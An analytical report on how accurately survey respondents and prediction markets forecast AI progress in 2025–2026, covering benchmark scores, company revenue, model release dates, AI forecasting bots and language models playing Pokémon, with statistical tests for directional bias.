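At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that follows AI progress, surveyed 421 people, asking them to forecast the state of AI a year later. Most came through the site's newsletter and its posts on X, and unlike a platform crowd, they answered once instead of updating as news arrived. According to Epoch AI, 73% claimed professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They were probably more likely than most groups to expect too much of AI in 2025.

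An advantage of the survey over the platforms is that respondents all made their forecasts at about the same time, a year before the outcomes. In the table, the starting scores include o3's results where OpenAI had reported them. The last column shows the actual gain divided by the gain the median respondent expected.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
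| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 227% |

Only the SWE-bench Verified score was clearly lower than the respondents expected. Some had argued that the benchmark's tasks suited reasoning models and that companies cared about it enough to train for it. Others reasoned that benchmark scores usually approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb. More specialised forecasters also overestimated the score. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the group's scenario, *AI 2027*, put the score at 85% by mid-2025, when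 the best result was 74.5%.

Respondents underestimated scores on Cybench, a hacking test. Many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would attract scrutiny, but companies published them. Other respondents judged the tasks hard and didn't extend the existing trend.

The accurate forecast on FrontierMath deserves some suspicion because o3 was announced in the middle of the survey. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 ranked respondents who answered before the announcement and 275 who answered after. Those who answered after were generally more optimistic, according to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025). The median of 40% therefore mixes people who thought the best score was 2% with people who had just seen it reach 24%. Metaculus's small crowd, forecasting in February after the announcement, gave 65.7%.

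That small crowd wasn't generally more optimistic than the survey. In February 2025 the Metaculus medians were 77.3% for SWE-bench Verified, 52.3% for OSWorld, 62.3% for Cybench and $19.7 billion for revenue, all lower than the outcomes. But each median came from only three or four people, so they are better read as a few individuals' opinions.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for a rise in cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, compared with the 1.55 rises implied by the forecasts. A fourth question, on persuasion, couldn't be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category. The three results aren't independent, since one company made every decision.

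Respondents made their largest error on revenue. Part of it came from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the three companies' combined revenue was closer to $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to multiply by about 3.4, which would give roughly $22 billion from the December figure. Stale data accounts for about $6 billion of the $14 billion shortfall, and the rest is growth that respondents didn't foresee.

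The respondents did overestimate public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did. That question is about politics, though, so counting it with the capability questions would make the respondents look more optimistic about AI than they were.

### Cotra's errors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, came third in the survey. She registered her answers on 13 December 2024, about a week before o3 was announced. In her own review, she says her forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. She overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 exceeded her forecast almost immediately.

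In 2025 customers spent far more on AI than she predicted, while test scores rose a little less than she predicted. She had expected to err in the opposite direction. The usual view, which matched her impression of earlier years, is that people underestimate test scores and overestimate how useful AI will be in practice.

The revenue question was for December's revenue multiplied by twelve. She first thought she had misread it as the total for the year, which did turn out close to her $17 billion. Then she realised that she had probably just multiplied the survey's starting figure, in which case the misreading made no difference. With the $6.4 billion baseline, the same multiple would have given about $24 billion, still short of the outcome but not embarrassingly so.

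Her account is useful because she wrote down her forecasts in advance and graded all of them, though it covers only one person over one year. Among the other respondents, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave more aggressive benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

### "Weakly general AI"

The best-known AI questions on Metaculus are about dates much further away. In one, forecasters predict when somebody will publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system. To qualify, a single system has to pass a type of Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person), answer questions about ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics part of an American college entrance exam, and learn the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited practice.

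In August 2025 the crowd's median date was April 2027. By July 2026 it had moved sixteen months later, to August 2028. The question had not resolved, and April 2027 was still nine months away, so the change does not establish that the crowd had expected AI too soon. The August 2025 forecast could still prove more accurate than the July 2026 one.

Some of the movement would have happened even if nobody had changed their mind about AI. Under the same constant-rate assumption as for DeepSeek V4, a forecaster who expects a median wait of 20 months still expects a further 20 months after 11 months pass without the event. The crowd's median would therefore have moved to March 2028 by July 2026 from the passage of time alone. The remaining five months need another explanation, such as discouraging news, a change in who was forecasting or a stricter reading of the rules.

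Waiting explains less of the difference between the two medians if forecasters had concentrated most of their probability around spring 2027. Checking this would require the whole distribution, because the medians don't show how concentrated the forecasts were.

The forecast can be partly scored while the question is still open. If the monthly chance is constant, the August 2025 forecast implied about a 32% probability that the event would happen by July 2026 (1 − 0.5^(11/20)). The event hadn't happened by then, so its eventual date will be above the 32nd percentile of that forecast. This is very mild evidence that the crowd's forecast was too early.

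The same distribution also contains deadline forecasts that can soon be scored. Assuming the constant rate, the August 2025 crowd gave the event roughly a 44% chance of happening by the end of 2026. If it doesn't happen by then, the signed error for that deadline will be +44 points, regardless of how long the date question stays open. A researcher should take the probability from Metaculus's stored distribution, because the constant rate is only a substitute for it. Older forecasts whose median dates have already passed are even more informative because more time has passed since they were made, but together they would still count as one result.

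The question also stays open until somebody demonstrates all the required abilities in one system, and companies have little commercial reason to test an AI on *Montezuma's Revenge*. An AI might be able to meet the conditions well before anyone tests it. Part of the later median could therefore reflect doubts about whether anybody will run the test.

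## Questions on what AI agents would do

Questions about what AI agents will do in the world often lack the fixed tasks and scoring of a benchmark such as OSWorld, where AI systems scored higher in 2025 than forecasters expected. To resolve a hypothetical question on whether an AI agent will book a family holiday unaided by December, somebody would have to give an agent the job and publish the result. The rules would have to specify whether the booking still counts if a person enters the card number or completes a website's check that the customer is human. One successful booking would also not show that the agent can do the job reliably.

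Many questions about AI agents need only one success to resolve yes. An agent that succeeds at a task 10% of the time has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts (1 − 0.9^20). A crowd could therefore be right to give a successful demonstration an 88% chance even if the agent is too unreliable for regular use. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by fixing a success rate, usually 50%. METR sometimes uses 80%, which gives a shorter horizon for the same agent.

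### Whether an AI would out-forecast Metaculus

Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* would resolve yes if an AI system beat Metaculus' crowd forecast before 2026. The system could use any amount of scaffolding, which is software that guides a model through a task, for example by having it search the news before it answers. Traders put the probability at 60% in April 2025, 47% in October and 51% in December, by which time 50 people had traded.

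The question had a fallback, so these prices are not simply the chance that an AI would win. If nobody had shown an AI winning, and no negative result came out in the last quarter of 2025, the question would resolve to the creator's own estimate of the probability that it could be done. This meant the probability that one engineer could, in four months, adapt a pre-2026 AI to get a better average Brier score than the community on Metaculus' yes-or-no questions. The creator, whose estimate could set the payout, promised not to trade.

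Suppose traders expected a 5% chance of a demonstrated win, a 25% chance of a negative result and a 70% chance of the fallback, with the creator's credence at about 65%. The fair price would be 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.65, or about 51%. December's price is therefore compatible with traders thinking a demonstrated win was very unlikely.

Forecasters on Metaculus itself were much less hopeful. In December 2024, the 166 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI program be better than humans* (2021) had a median forecast of August 2030 and a lower quartile of 26 March 2026, so they saw less than a 25% chance of it happening before 2026. The rules differ and the forecasts are four months apart, but the fallback probably explains much of the gap.

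No AI seems to have met the main condition in time. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026) reported that people still outperformed AI models, and projected that the models could pass its community by April. A negative result may also have come out in the last quarter of 2025. *Q2 AI Benchmark Results* (Wilson and johnbash, 2025), published on 28 October, reported that Metaculus' professional forecasters had kept a clear lead over bots. But the professionals are stronger than the community, so a bot could lose to them and still beat the community. The price of 51% in December suggests traders didn't think this report had settled the question.

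That would leave the matter to the creator's judgment, and the evidence since then is mixed. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Metaculus estimated that good scaffolding helped as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. If models without scaffolding had passed the community in April 2026, a well-scaffolded one could have matched it around July 2025, well before the deadline.

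But the April projection seems to have been too early. In November 2026, Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* listed its best model, Claude Opus 5, at 15.92, below two scores of 24.43 and 34.15 that probably belong to the community and the professionals. If so, a scaffolded system with a nine-month lead would have drawn level with either group in February 2026 at the earliest, after the deadline. Some people in the field thought the lead was longer than nine months, while *The AI Forecasting Agenda* put it at about six months for specialised systems.

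This question can't enter a tally until its official resolution is taken from Manifold's own record. If it resolved no, the signed errors are +60, +47 and +51 points. If the creator resolved it at 70%, the errors are −10, −23 and −19 points, and they would belong in a separate list because they would measure how well traders guessed one person's opinion.

### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Those hours are under a quarter of the four months of engineering in Manifold's fallback, but Liang presumably had better models to build on than anyone had in 2025.

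The same win a year earlier would not have settled Manifold's question, because the Cup ranks individual entrants and the question compared an AI with the combined forecast of a whole crowd, which usually beats most of its members. A Cup also has only about fifty questions, all resolving within four months, so luck matters a lot. Only two people and two AIs from the spring top ten were in the top ten again midway through the summer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, likens Cup results to exhibition matches, even though Preseen had just come third in a Cup.

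The ForecastBench benchmark provides stronger evidence. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that one system had ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and RAND. This result is still weak evidence of what a pre-2026 system could have done.

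In July, Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning that summer's Cup. A bot won, so the forecast was 85 points too low. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quoted the forecast before the result was known, so nobody picked it for being wrong. The forecasters also gave a 95% chance that a bot would win some Cup before 2030, but that deadline has not yet passed. By August, AIs held five of the top ten places, including first, so a later forecast would probably have been much closer.

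Metaculus' professionals made an even larger error in early 2025, when they gave a 0.7% chance that one of the site's own bots would finish in the top 100 of a quarterly Cup. One did, and the bots that forecast the question had put the chance at 81%. The professionals had seen two of the site's bots ranked 277th and 299th and expected them to stay there. Metaculus lists this question among those where bots and professionals differed most, so it is weak evidence of how often the professionals underestimate AI.

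### Pokémon and the help an agent gets

In early 2025 Anthropic began streaming attempts by its model Claude to finish the video game *Pokémon Red*. David Hershey, who wrote the software that connected Claude to the game, doubted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would ever finish, according to The Information. The model had spent at least a day lost in one cave.

A small neural network trained specifically on *Pokémon Red* had already finished the game in February 2025, as *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* mentions. Question writers therefore limited their questions to large language models, and some banned special training. These limits left open how much other software could do for the model. *Research Notes*, an anonymous account of running three models on the game, found that results depend heavily on how much this software does.

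A trader on Manifold's *Will an LLM other than Claude beat Pokémon Red before Claude does?* complained that Claude already got too much help from a pathfinding tool and a constantly updated record of the game. Another trader described an extreme case of such help, an "AI" that looks up which random sequence the game is using and then follows a stored list of button presses.

Manifold's *Will an LLM become a Pokèmon Master by the end of 2025?* shows how much one ruling can affect a question's resolution. The rules allowed unlimited attempts, stored notes and general improvements during a run, but no hints about a particular obstacle. By 2 May 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished *Pokémon Blue*, which is nearly identical to the game the question was about. The question's creator didn't count the run because the developer running Gemini had added a second model partway through to solve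 the boulder-pushing puzzles.

On 4 June the question's creator decided that Gemini's second run would count, even though it also had a boulder-puzzle solver, because the solver had been there from the start. The set-up also gave Gemini a map of everything it had seen and a list of the squares it could reach, which the creator called "on the edge" of what was acceptable. The question resolved yes on 10 June. If the developer had stopped after the first run, the question could have resolved no months after a language model had finished the game.

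Manifold's price was 85% on 7 June, which gives an error of −15 points. But that was three days after the ruling and three days before the resolution, so it is weak evidence of the crowd's foresight. The point a quarter of the way to the deadline fell around mid-May, between the creator's two decisions, and the midpoint fell around the start of August, after the question had resolved.

Manifold's *Before which date at midnight EDT in 2025 will any model conquer* covered the same achievement with a series of deadlines. In April, traders gave a 6% chance of a finish by 31 May and a 54% chance of one by 15 September. Human intervention would disqualify a run, but the developer could change the model's settings. The error for 31 May is −94 points if the boulder-puzzle model counted as a change of settings, and +6 if it counted as intervention. The 15 September deadline almost certainly resolved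 yes, for an error of −46.

The question on whether another model would finish *Pokémon Red* before Claude has better early prices. Manifold's price was 44% on 1 March 2025, with five traders, 38% on 10 March and 41% on 16 April. The question resolved yes on 12 June, so the errors would be −56, −62 and −59 points, but the market was due to close in 2027, so the deadline rule excludes it for now. The yes also shows only that another company's model finished the game first.

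Forecasters may have expected too much of Claude. An early forecast on Metaculus' *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game?* (2025) had a median of 13 July 2025, but by August the median had moved past 31 December. If Claude didn't finish in 2025, the early forecast had given that outcome a 4.9% chance, though that forecast came from only five people.

### Agent questions chosen by size

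Choosing questions by how many people took part gives a fairer sample. The table covers questions about AI forecasters and about language models playing Pokémon that had at least 75 traders or forecasters and a deadline before 4 December 2026. Where one creator made a series of markets, it includes only the largest. This leaves out the markets on later Claude runs, which had 91 traders for Claude Opus 4.5 and 73 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*.

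| Question | People | Help allowed | Early forecast | Later forecast | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best bot's score as a share of the top five's, Summer 2025 Metaculus Cup | 127 | Whatever its maker built in | Median 56.9%, summer 2025 | – | Settled 16 September 2025, value unconfirmed | Percentile position needed |
| Claude gets four gym badges in its fourth Pokémon run | 110 | Anthropic's set-up, which could change during the run | 73%, July 2025 | 37%, August 2025 | Unconfirmed | +73 and +37 if no |
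| A language model finishes a Pokémon game by the end of 2025 | 84 | General tools, no hints | – | 85%, 7 June 2025 | Yes | −15 |
| AI beats 95% of Manifold users before 2026 | 77 | Not specified | – | 15%, December 2025 | Unconfirmed | +15 if no |

Only one of the four questions has both a price and a confirmed outcome, and that price dates from three days before the question resolved, which is too little evidence to infer a trend in either direction.

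Metaculus' *What will be the score ratio of the highest performing bot* (2025) is the easiest question to complete, because the official value would show the result's percentile in the crowd's forecast. When 82 people had forecast, the middle half of the distribution ran from 43.7% to 67.4%.

Manifold's *What will happen during the fourth run of Claude Plays Pokemon?* is harder to score. It had dozens of separate answers, from catching a Pikachu to misspelling a Pokémon's name, and they should count as one event because the same run decided all of them. In July, the listed closing date was 15 August, but by August it had moved to 15 December. The creator also planned to cancel any answer that was too annoying to check, so the answers that remain may not be typical.

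METR is a research organisation and runs the tests itself, so questions that use its measure don't depend on a volunteer. In December 2025 Manifold traders gave a 50% chance that a publicly known model would reach an 80% time horizon of an hour and a half by September 2026, so the error will be 50 points whether the question resolves yes or no. The questions about METR's 50% horizon in 2026 can't be counted until the end of December.

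### Three reasons for a no

An agent question resolves yes only if the agent can do the task, somebody runs the test in time, and the result satisfies the rules. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the agent can do the task, a 60% chance that somebody tests it in time if it can, and an 80% chance that the result satisfies the rules if both of those happen. The chance of a yes is then 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 38%. A crowd that judged the agent's ability correctly but ignored the other two conditions would forecast 80%, which is 42 points too high.

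An agent fails when it falls short in a proper test, as the bots did against Metaculus' professional forecasters in 2025. Anyone who expected the bots to win would have overestimated AI.

A question can also resolve no because nobody ran the test. The question on beating 95% of Manifold users required someone to choose a set of objective markets and compare an AI with the site's users on them. December's price of 15% could reflect doubts that anyone would do this as much as doubts about AI. Stopping an attempt early can also lead to a no. Under the rules for Claude's fourth run, all open answers would resolve no once the game was reset, and Manifold's *What milestones will the (on-screen) Step Count reach in ClaudePlaysPokemon?* warned traders that the experiment might end before Claude finished the game. If Anthropic resets a game because Claude has been stuck for weeks, though, the no mostly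 reflects the agent's failure.

A question's resolution rules can also exclude a real achievement, as they did with Gemini's first run. Like the missed GPT-5 deadlines, a "no" resolution caused by such an exclusion is a forecasting error but only weak evidence of slow progress in AI.

It is better to keep questions that nobody tested in the main average and record the reason for each no beside that average. A question can't resolve yes without a test, so dropping the untested questions removes only noes. For example, if the crowd forecasts ten questions at 50% and five resolve yes, it is perfectly calibrated. If nobody ran the test for three of the five noes, dropping those three leaves five yes outcomes out of seven, or 71%, and the crowd appears 21 points too cautious.

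## Whether the errors point one way

In the cases described so far, some crowds expected too much of AI and others too little. Many of these cases drew attention because something surprising had happened, so they can't show how often crowds err in each direction. Larger collections of questions are better evidence, although most either predate these cases or cover many subjects besides AI.

### A tournament on AI progress

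In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament on AI progress. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (July 2023), Prieto tested whether the forecasts on those 69 questions were biased in one direction.

For each question, Prieto calculated the percentile at which the true value fell in the crowd's forecast. Like Dillon, he reversed the scale where a lower number meant a better system, so a high percentile always meant faster progress than expected.

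Prieto then compared the 69 percentiles with the even spread expected from a calibrated crowd, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two. With 69 questions, that gap has to exceed about 16 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level, as it would, for example, if 42% of the results fell below the 25th percentile. He found no significant gap and therefore no evidence of an overall bias.

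Prieto then split the questions by subject and found that AI systems' benchmark scores rose faster than forecasters expected, while computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly than expected. Economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly lower than expected, but chance could explain that. In the pooled test, the benchmark errors and the other errors had largely cancelled out.

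Prieto doubted that AI improves faster than people expect while its effects on the world arrive more slowly, partly because some of the other measures had little to do with AI. The measures of computing power included the total capacity of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest had no graphics processors. Paper counts over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in research. Most of the questions also resolved before ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out or soon afterwards, so the study provides little evidence about the crowds of 2024 to 2026.

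The method avoids two common problems. Results above expectation don't enter the data sooner than results below it, because nobody can know a benchmark's best score on a fixed date before that date. Metaculus also closed the questions well before they resolved, often by a year or two, so the forecasts weren't made at the last minute. However, Prieto used the "Metaculus prediction", which gives more weight to forecasters with good records, instead of the community prediction that most people quote.

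When forecasters were too optimistic, they tended to miss by a wide margin. More results fell below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, four times as many would have fallen between the 10th and the 50th as below the 10th. Dillon also found in 2021 that the crowd's ranges on numeric AI questions were far too narrow.

Prieto's appendix covers an older set of questions, from late 2019 and early 2020, on Metaculus' separate AI site. Prieto again found no bias in the 34 that had resolved. Dillon's study drew on the same site, so the two results partly rest on the same questions.

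### What the Brier score left out

In 2023, Metaculus published a review of its forecasts about AI in response to a claim that they were barely better than chance. The review covered 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 questions about dates or quantities. On the yes-or-no questions, the crowd's Brier score was 0.207, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

The crowd's score of 0.207 on these 64 questions is worse than Metaculus's usual score of about 0.11, but the questions may have been harder. Metaculus simulated a crowd whose probabilities for these questions were exactly right, and that simulated crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The score is therefore compatible with perfect calibration, and also with a moderate bias in either direction, which the review did not measure.

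For dates and quantities, the review used the continuous ranked probability score, which turns a forecast distribution into a yes-or-no forecast at every possible threshold (below 10, below 11 and so on) and averages the Brier scores. The crowd scored 0.096, against 0.172 for spreading probability evenly over the range. In reply to a comment, Metaculus said the crowd had been overconfident on the worst of these questions, which fits Prieto's finding that the bad misses were very bad.

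One of the review's categories was called "Forecasting AI Progress". Prieto notes that the tournament study overlaps with both Dillon's and Metaculus' work, so the three don't count as separate confirmations.

### Manifold's excess covers every subject

*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* has the largest sample, a 2026 scrape of resolved Manifold markets. The gap between prices and outcomes was about 8 percentage points early on, 6 at the midpoint and 1 near resolution. These figures cover all subjects, from elections to personal goals, and the author did not publish separate ones for AI.

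The early gap also depends heavily on the filter that dropped markets lasting less than a week. Suppose 100 markets with 30 days to run are all correctly priced at 40%. Forty resolve yes, ten of them in the first week, and the other 60 resolve no at the deadline. The filter removes those ten, leaving 30 yes resolutions among 90 markets, or 33%. The correct price of 40% then looks 7 points too high, which is most of the gap reported from the scrape.

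The author conceded the flaw and tried to redo the work, but found it hard to filter only on what traders could have known while keeping the same markets in all three snapshots. The author does not seem to have published a corrected version.

AI markets resolved yes less often than markets site-wide (31.8% against 36%), but traders may also have priced them lower, so the gap doesn't show that traders overestimated AI. Opening at the site-wide average of roughly 44% would have made AI markets about 12 points too high, while opening at 32% would have left almost no bias on average.

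The scraped data can be used to compare how predictable different subjects were. The comparison uses a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecasts' Brier score to the Brier score from always forecasting the subject's base rate. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who always forecasts the base rate scores 0.

| Manifold tag | Markets | Resolved yes | Skill after 3 days | Skill at midpoint |
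|---|---|---|---|---|
| US politics | 6,146 | 35.6% | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 33.6% | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Space | 682 | 34.3% | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Sports | 3,412 | 41.3% | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| AI | 4,215 | 31.8% | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Economics | 3,099 | 40.3% | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Competition mathematics | 359 | 44.0% | 0.09 | 0.19 |

Traders forecast AI questions about as well as questions on sport or economics, and they did better on questions about OpenAI than on AI questions in general. These scores come from the same filtered sample, so small differences mean little. They also can't reveal a bias, because adding 8 percentage points to every forecast of an otherwise unbiased crowd would raise its Brier score by only 0.0064 (0.08 squared) and lower the AI skill score by about 0.03.

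The scraped data also showed that, for markets lasting about a year, prices a few days after opening contained almost no information beyond the base rate. If that holds for AI markets, a 60% price in the first week of January is very weak evidence of what traders would have believed after some thought.

### The nearest thing to an AI-only figure

The crowd's signed error on AI questions alone from 2023 to 2026 would largely settle whether the errors point one way, but nobody appears to have published it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), a paper mainly about whether AI models make the same forecasting mistakes as each other, has the closest substitute. It sorts resolved Metaculus questions by subject and gives the crowd's average signed error before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022.

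| Subject | Questions before / after | Signed error before | Signed error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 16 / 8 | +25.0 points | −8.1 points |
| Society | 31 / 15 | +13.3 | +2.7 |
| Geopolitics | 90 / 19 | +6.8 | −6.5 |
| Economics | 20 / 11 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Health | 34 / 6 | −1.6 | +16.8 |

Before ChatGPT's release, the crowd overestimated technology questions more than those on any other subject. It overestimated the other four subjects by about 6 points on average, weighted by number of questions. After the release, technology was the most underestimated subject, while the average overestimate for the other four fell to about 1 point. Spiro suggests that Metaculus users, who know technology well, may have learned to correct for overconfidence there.

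Eight questions are too few to support that explanation. If the error on a single question typically varies by 40 points, the average over eight has a standard error of 14, so −8 could easily be chance. The earlier +25 is stronger evidence, at about two and a half standard errors from zero, but it is also the most extreme result among five subjects, and one of five will often look unusual by chance.

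The change of sign is also doubtful because Spiro collected every question that had resolved by December 2025 and doesn't mention removing those that resolved before their deadlines. Questions that resolved yes early may therefore have pushed the later figures down. "Technology" also covers more than AI. The figures are at best weak evidence that the crowd was too optimistic up to 2022 and has been less so since.

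The tool that accompanies *Empirical calibration of Polymarket* (2026) may be the quickest way to measure bias on Polymarket. It uses data collected in April 2026 on 7,661 markets, which readers can filter by category and time before settlement. The post's headline Brier score of 0.025 is for prices 24 hours out, when most answers are nearly known, so the longest available time before settlement is better for detecting bias.

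### The yearly ACX contests

The blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX) holds a contest every January to forecast the year's events. The organisers fix the questions and the snapshot date before anybody knows the outcomes, which makes these contests unusually good for measuring bias.

Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) reports on a contest in which about 3,300 people answered fifty questions. Metaculus' forecasts would have placed in the 99.5th percentile of entrants and Manifold's in the 89th. Manifold did worse than the median of 150 randomly chosen participants, although its typical market had about that many traders. The biggest surprises were that Bitcoin ended the year above $30,000, that inflation fell so fast, that President Biden's approval rating stayed low and that SpaceX's Starship rocket didn't reach orbit. None of these was about AI, but the Starship result most resembles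 a late model release, because people expected a company to finish something sooner than it did.

Metaculus' *ACX 2024 Prediction Contest* (2024) had 37 questions, including RyanBeck's about an AI winning a Codeforces contest, and counted only forecasts made by 21 January. In early 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Try The 2025 ACX/Metaculus Forecasting Contest* (2025) said that Metaculus had asked to delay announcing the 2024 winners because of unspecified complications.

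Metaculus' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest* (2025) lists 36 questions, some on AI. Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective*, written by one of the entrants, counted 32 yes-or-no questions with a definite outcome and gave the crowd a Brier score of 0.17. The entrant clearly beat the crowd on two questions by doubting that much would change: whether any of five large technology companies would accept cryptocurrency as payment, and whether American deportations would at least double. The crowd clearly beat the entrant on whether Donald Trump would fall out with Elon Musk, which he did. These questions were picked because one person's forecasts differed from the crowd's, and none was about what AI can do.

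The contests haven't yet produced a figure for AI questions, but someone could calculate one fairly easily by taking every AI question from 2023 on and comparing the number of yes outcomes implied by the crowd's forecasts at the January deadline with the number that occurred. The latest deadline was 17 January 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026), and that year's questions can be added once the questions' own deadlines have passed.

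### The cases in one table

The table below lists the individual cases, one row per event. They are not a random sample. Some were chosen because they were famous, and others because someone happened to save a copy of a page on a useful date.

Each row uses the earliest dated forecast, excluding crowds known to have had fewer than ten people. "Late" means that the event came after the crowd's median date or that a score was below the median, and "early" means the opposite. The medians for DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 are implied by market prices. On yes-or-no questions, a no counts as late if the forecast was above 50%, and a yes counts as early if it was below 50%. Everything else is "as expected".

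Two rows have only an undated or closing forecast, but both questions resolved as the crowd expected, so they don't affect the count. One is the Codeforces question, and the other is Metaculus' *Will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad*, which had 38 forecasters and a deadline of October 2024.

| Event | Type | Crowd forecast | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
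| GPT-5 | Release | December 2023, Metaculus: median September 2024 | August 2025 | Late |
| DeepSeek V4 | Release | 12 March 2026, Polymarket: median 13 April | 24 April 2026 | Late |
| GPT-5.5 | Release | 16 April 2026, Polymarket: median about 21 April | 23 April 2026 | Late |
| GPT-6 | Release | September 2025, Metaculus: median May 2027 | September 2026 | Not yet countable |
| Grok 5 | Release | 25 April 2026, Polymarket: median August 2027 | Apparently not out by early October 2026 | Not yet countable |
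| Best FrontierMath score of 2025 | Test | 12 February 2025, Manifold: median 50–65% | 40.7% | Late |
| AI gold at the 2025 Olympiad | Test | 31 January 2025, Manifold: 77% | Yes | As expected |
| Public language model with Olympiad gold by October 2024 | Test | Undated, Metaculus: 10% | No | As expected |
| AI wins a Codeforces contest in 2024 | Test | Closing forecast, RyanBeck: 0.8% | No | As expected |
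| Language model finishes a Pokémon game | Agent | April 2025, Manifold: 54% by 15 September | By June 2025 | Early |
| Bot wins the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup | Agent | July 2026, Metaculus: 15% | Yes | Early |

The count includes only events whose median date has passed. An event with a median in 2027 can't be late yet, so including it now would bias the count toward early results. GPT-6 came many months before its 2027 median date, so the count will not include it until then.

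That leaves four late events and two early ones. A sign test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if each event were equally likely to fall before or after the crowd's median. Six events can then fall in 64 equally likely ways, 22 of which include at least four late events (15 with four, 6 with five and 1 with six). Doubling that to include equally uneven splits toward early events gives 44 out of 64, or 69%, so the count is consistent with a crowd that has no bias.

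Six events are far too few to rule out a large bias in the crowd's forecasts. Even if the crowd had no bias, a split at least as lopsided as five to one would occur 22% of the time, so only a unanimous result would have passed the usual 5% threshold. If 70% of AI events really came later than the crowd's median, a test would need about 50 independent events to have a good chance of detecting the bias.

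### How the count changes with other choices

Several reasonable choices would have given a different count.

| Version of the count | Late | Early | Chance of a split this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table | 4 | 2 | 69% |
| GPT-6 counted as early | 4 | 3 | 100% |
| Six very small crowds added | 5 | 7 | 77% |
| Five unconfirmed events added, all late | 9 | 2 | 7% |
| Five unconfirmed events added, all early | 4 | 7 | 55% |
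| Latest forecast instead of earliest | 2 | 6 | 29% |

The six small crowds had three to five forecasters each. In February 2025, four of them forecast SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld, Cybench and AI companies' revenue, and all four medians were too low. Another group of five expected Claude to finish *Pokémon Red* by July 2025, but it had not done so by then.

The sixth forecast was about ARC, a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) had four forecasters and a median of July 2026. It resolved to 20 December 2024, a year and a half before the median and earlier than the crowd's lower quartile. But two weeks later, Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* was still open, with 11 forecasters and a median of July 2025 for what looks like the same achievement. Presumably the two questions had different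 rules about which result counts, so the first question's resolution doesn't determine the second's.

The second ARC question covers one of the five unconfirmed events. Another is a public language model winning Olympiad gold. In March 2025, the 15 people who had forecast on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* gave a median date of 21 November 2025. A third is an AI reaching a Codeforces rating of 4,000 or more by the end of 2025, which 28 traders on Manifold's *Top score on codeforces by an AI model* gave a 66% chance that April. The best AI rating announced at the end of 2024 was 2,727, and the best human rating was 3,985. The last two events are Claude earning four gym badges, which was given a 73% chance, and an AI out-forecasting Metaculus, which was given 60%.

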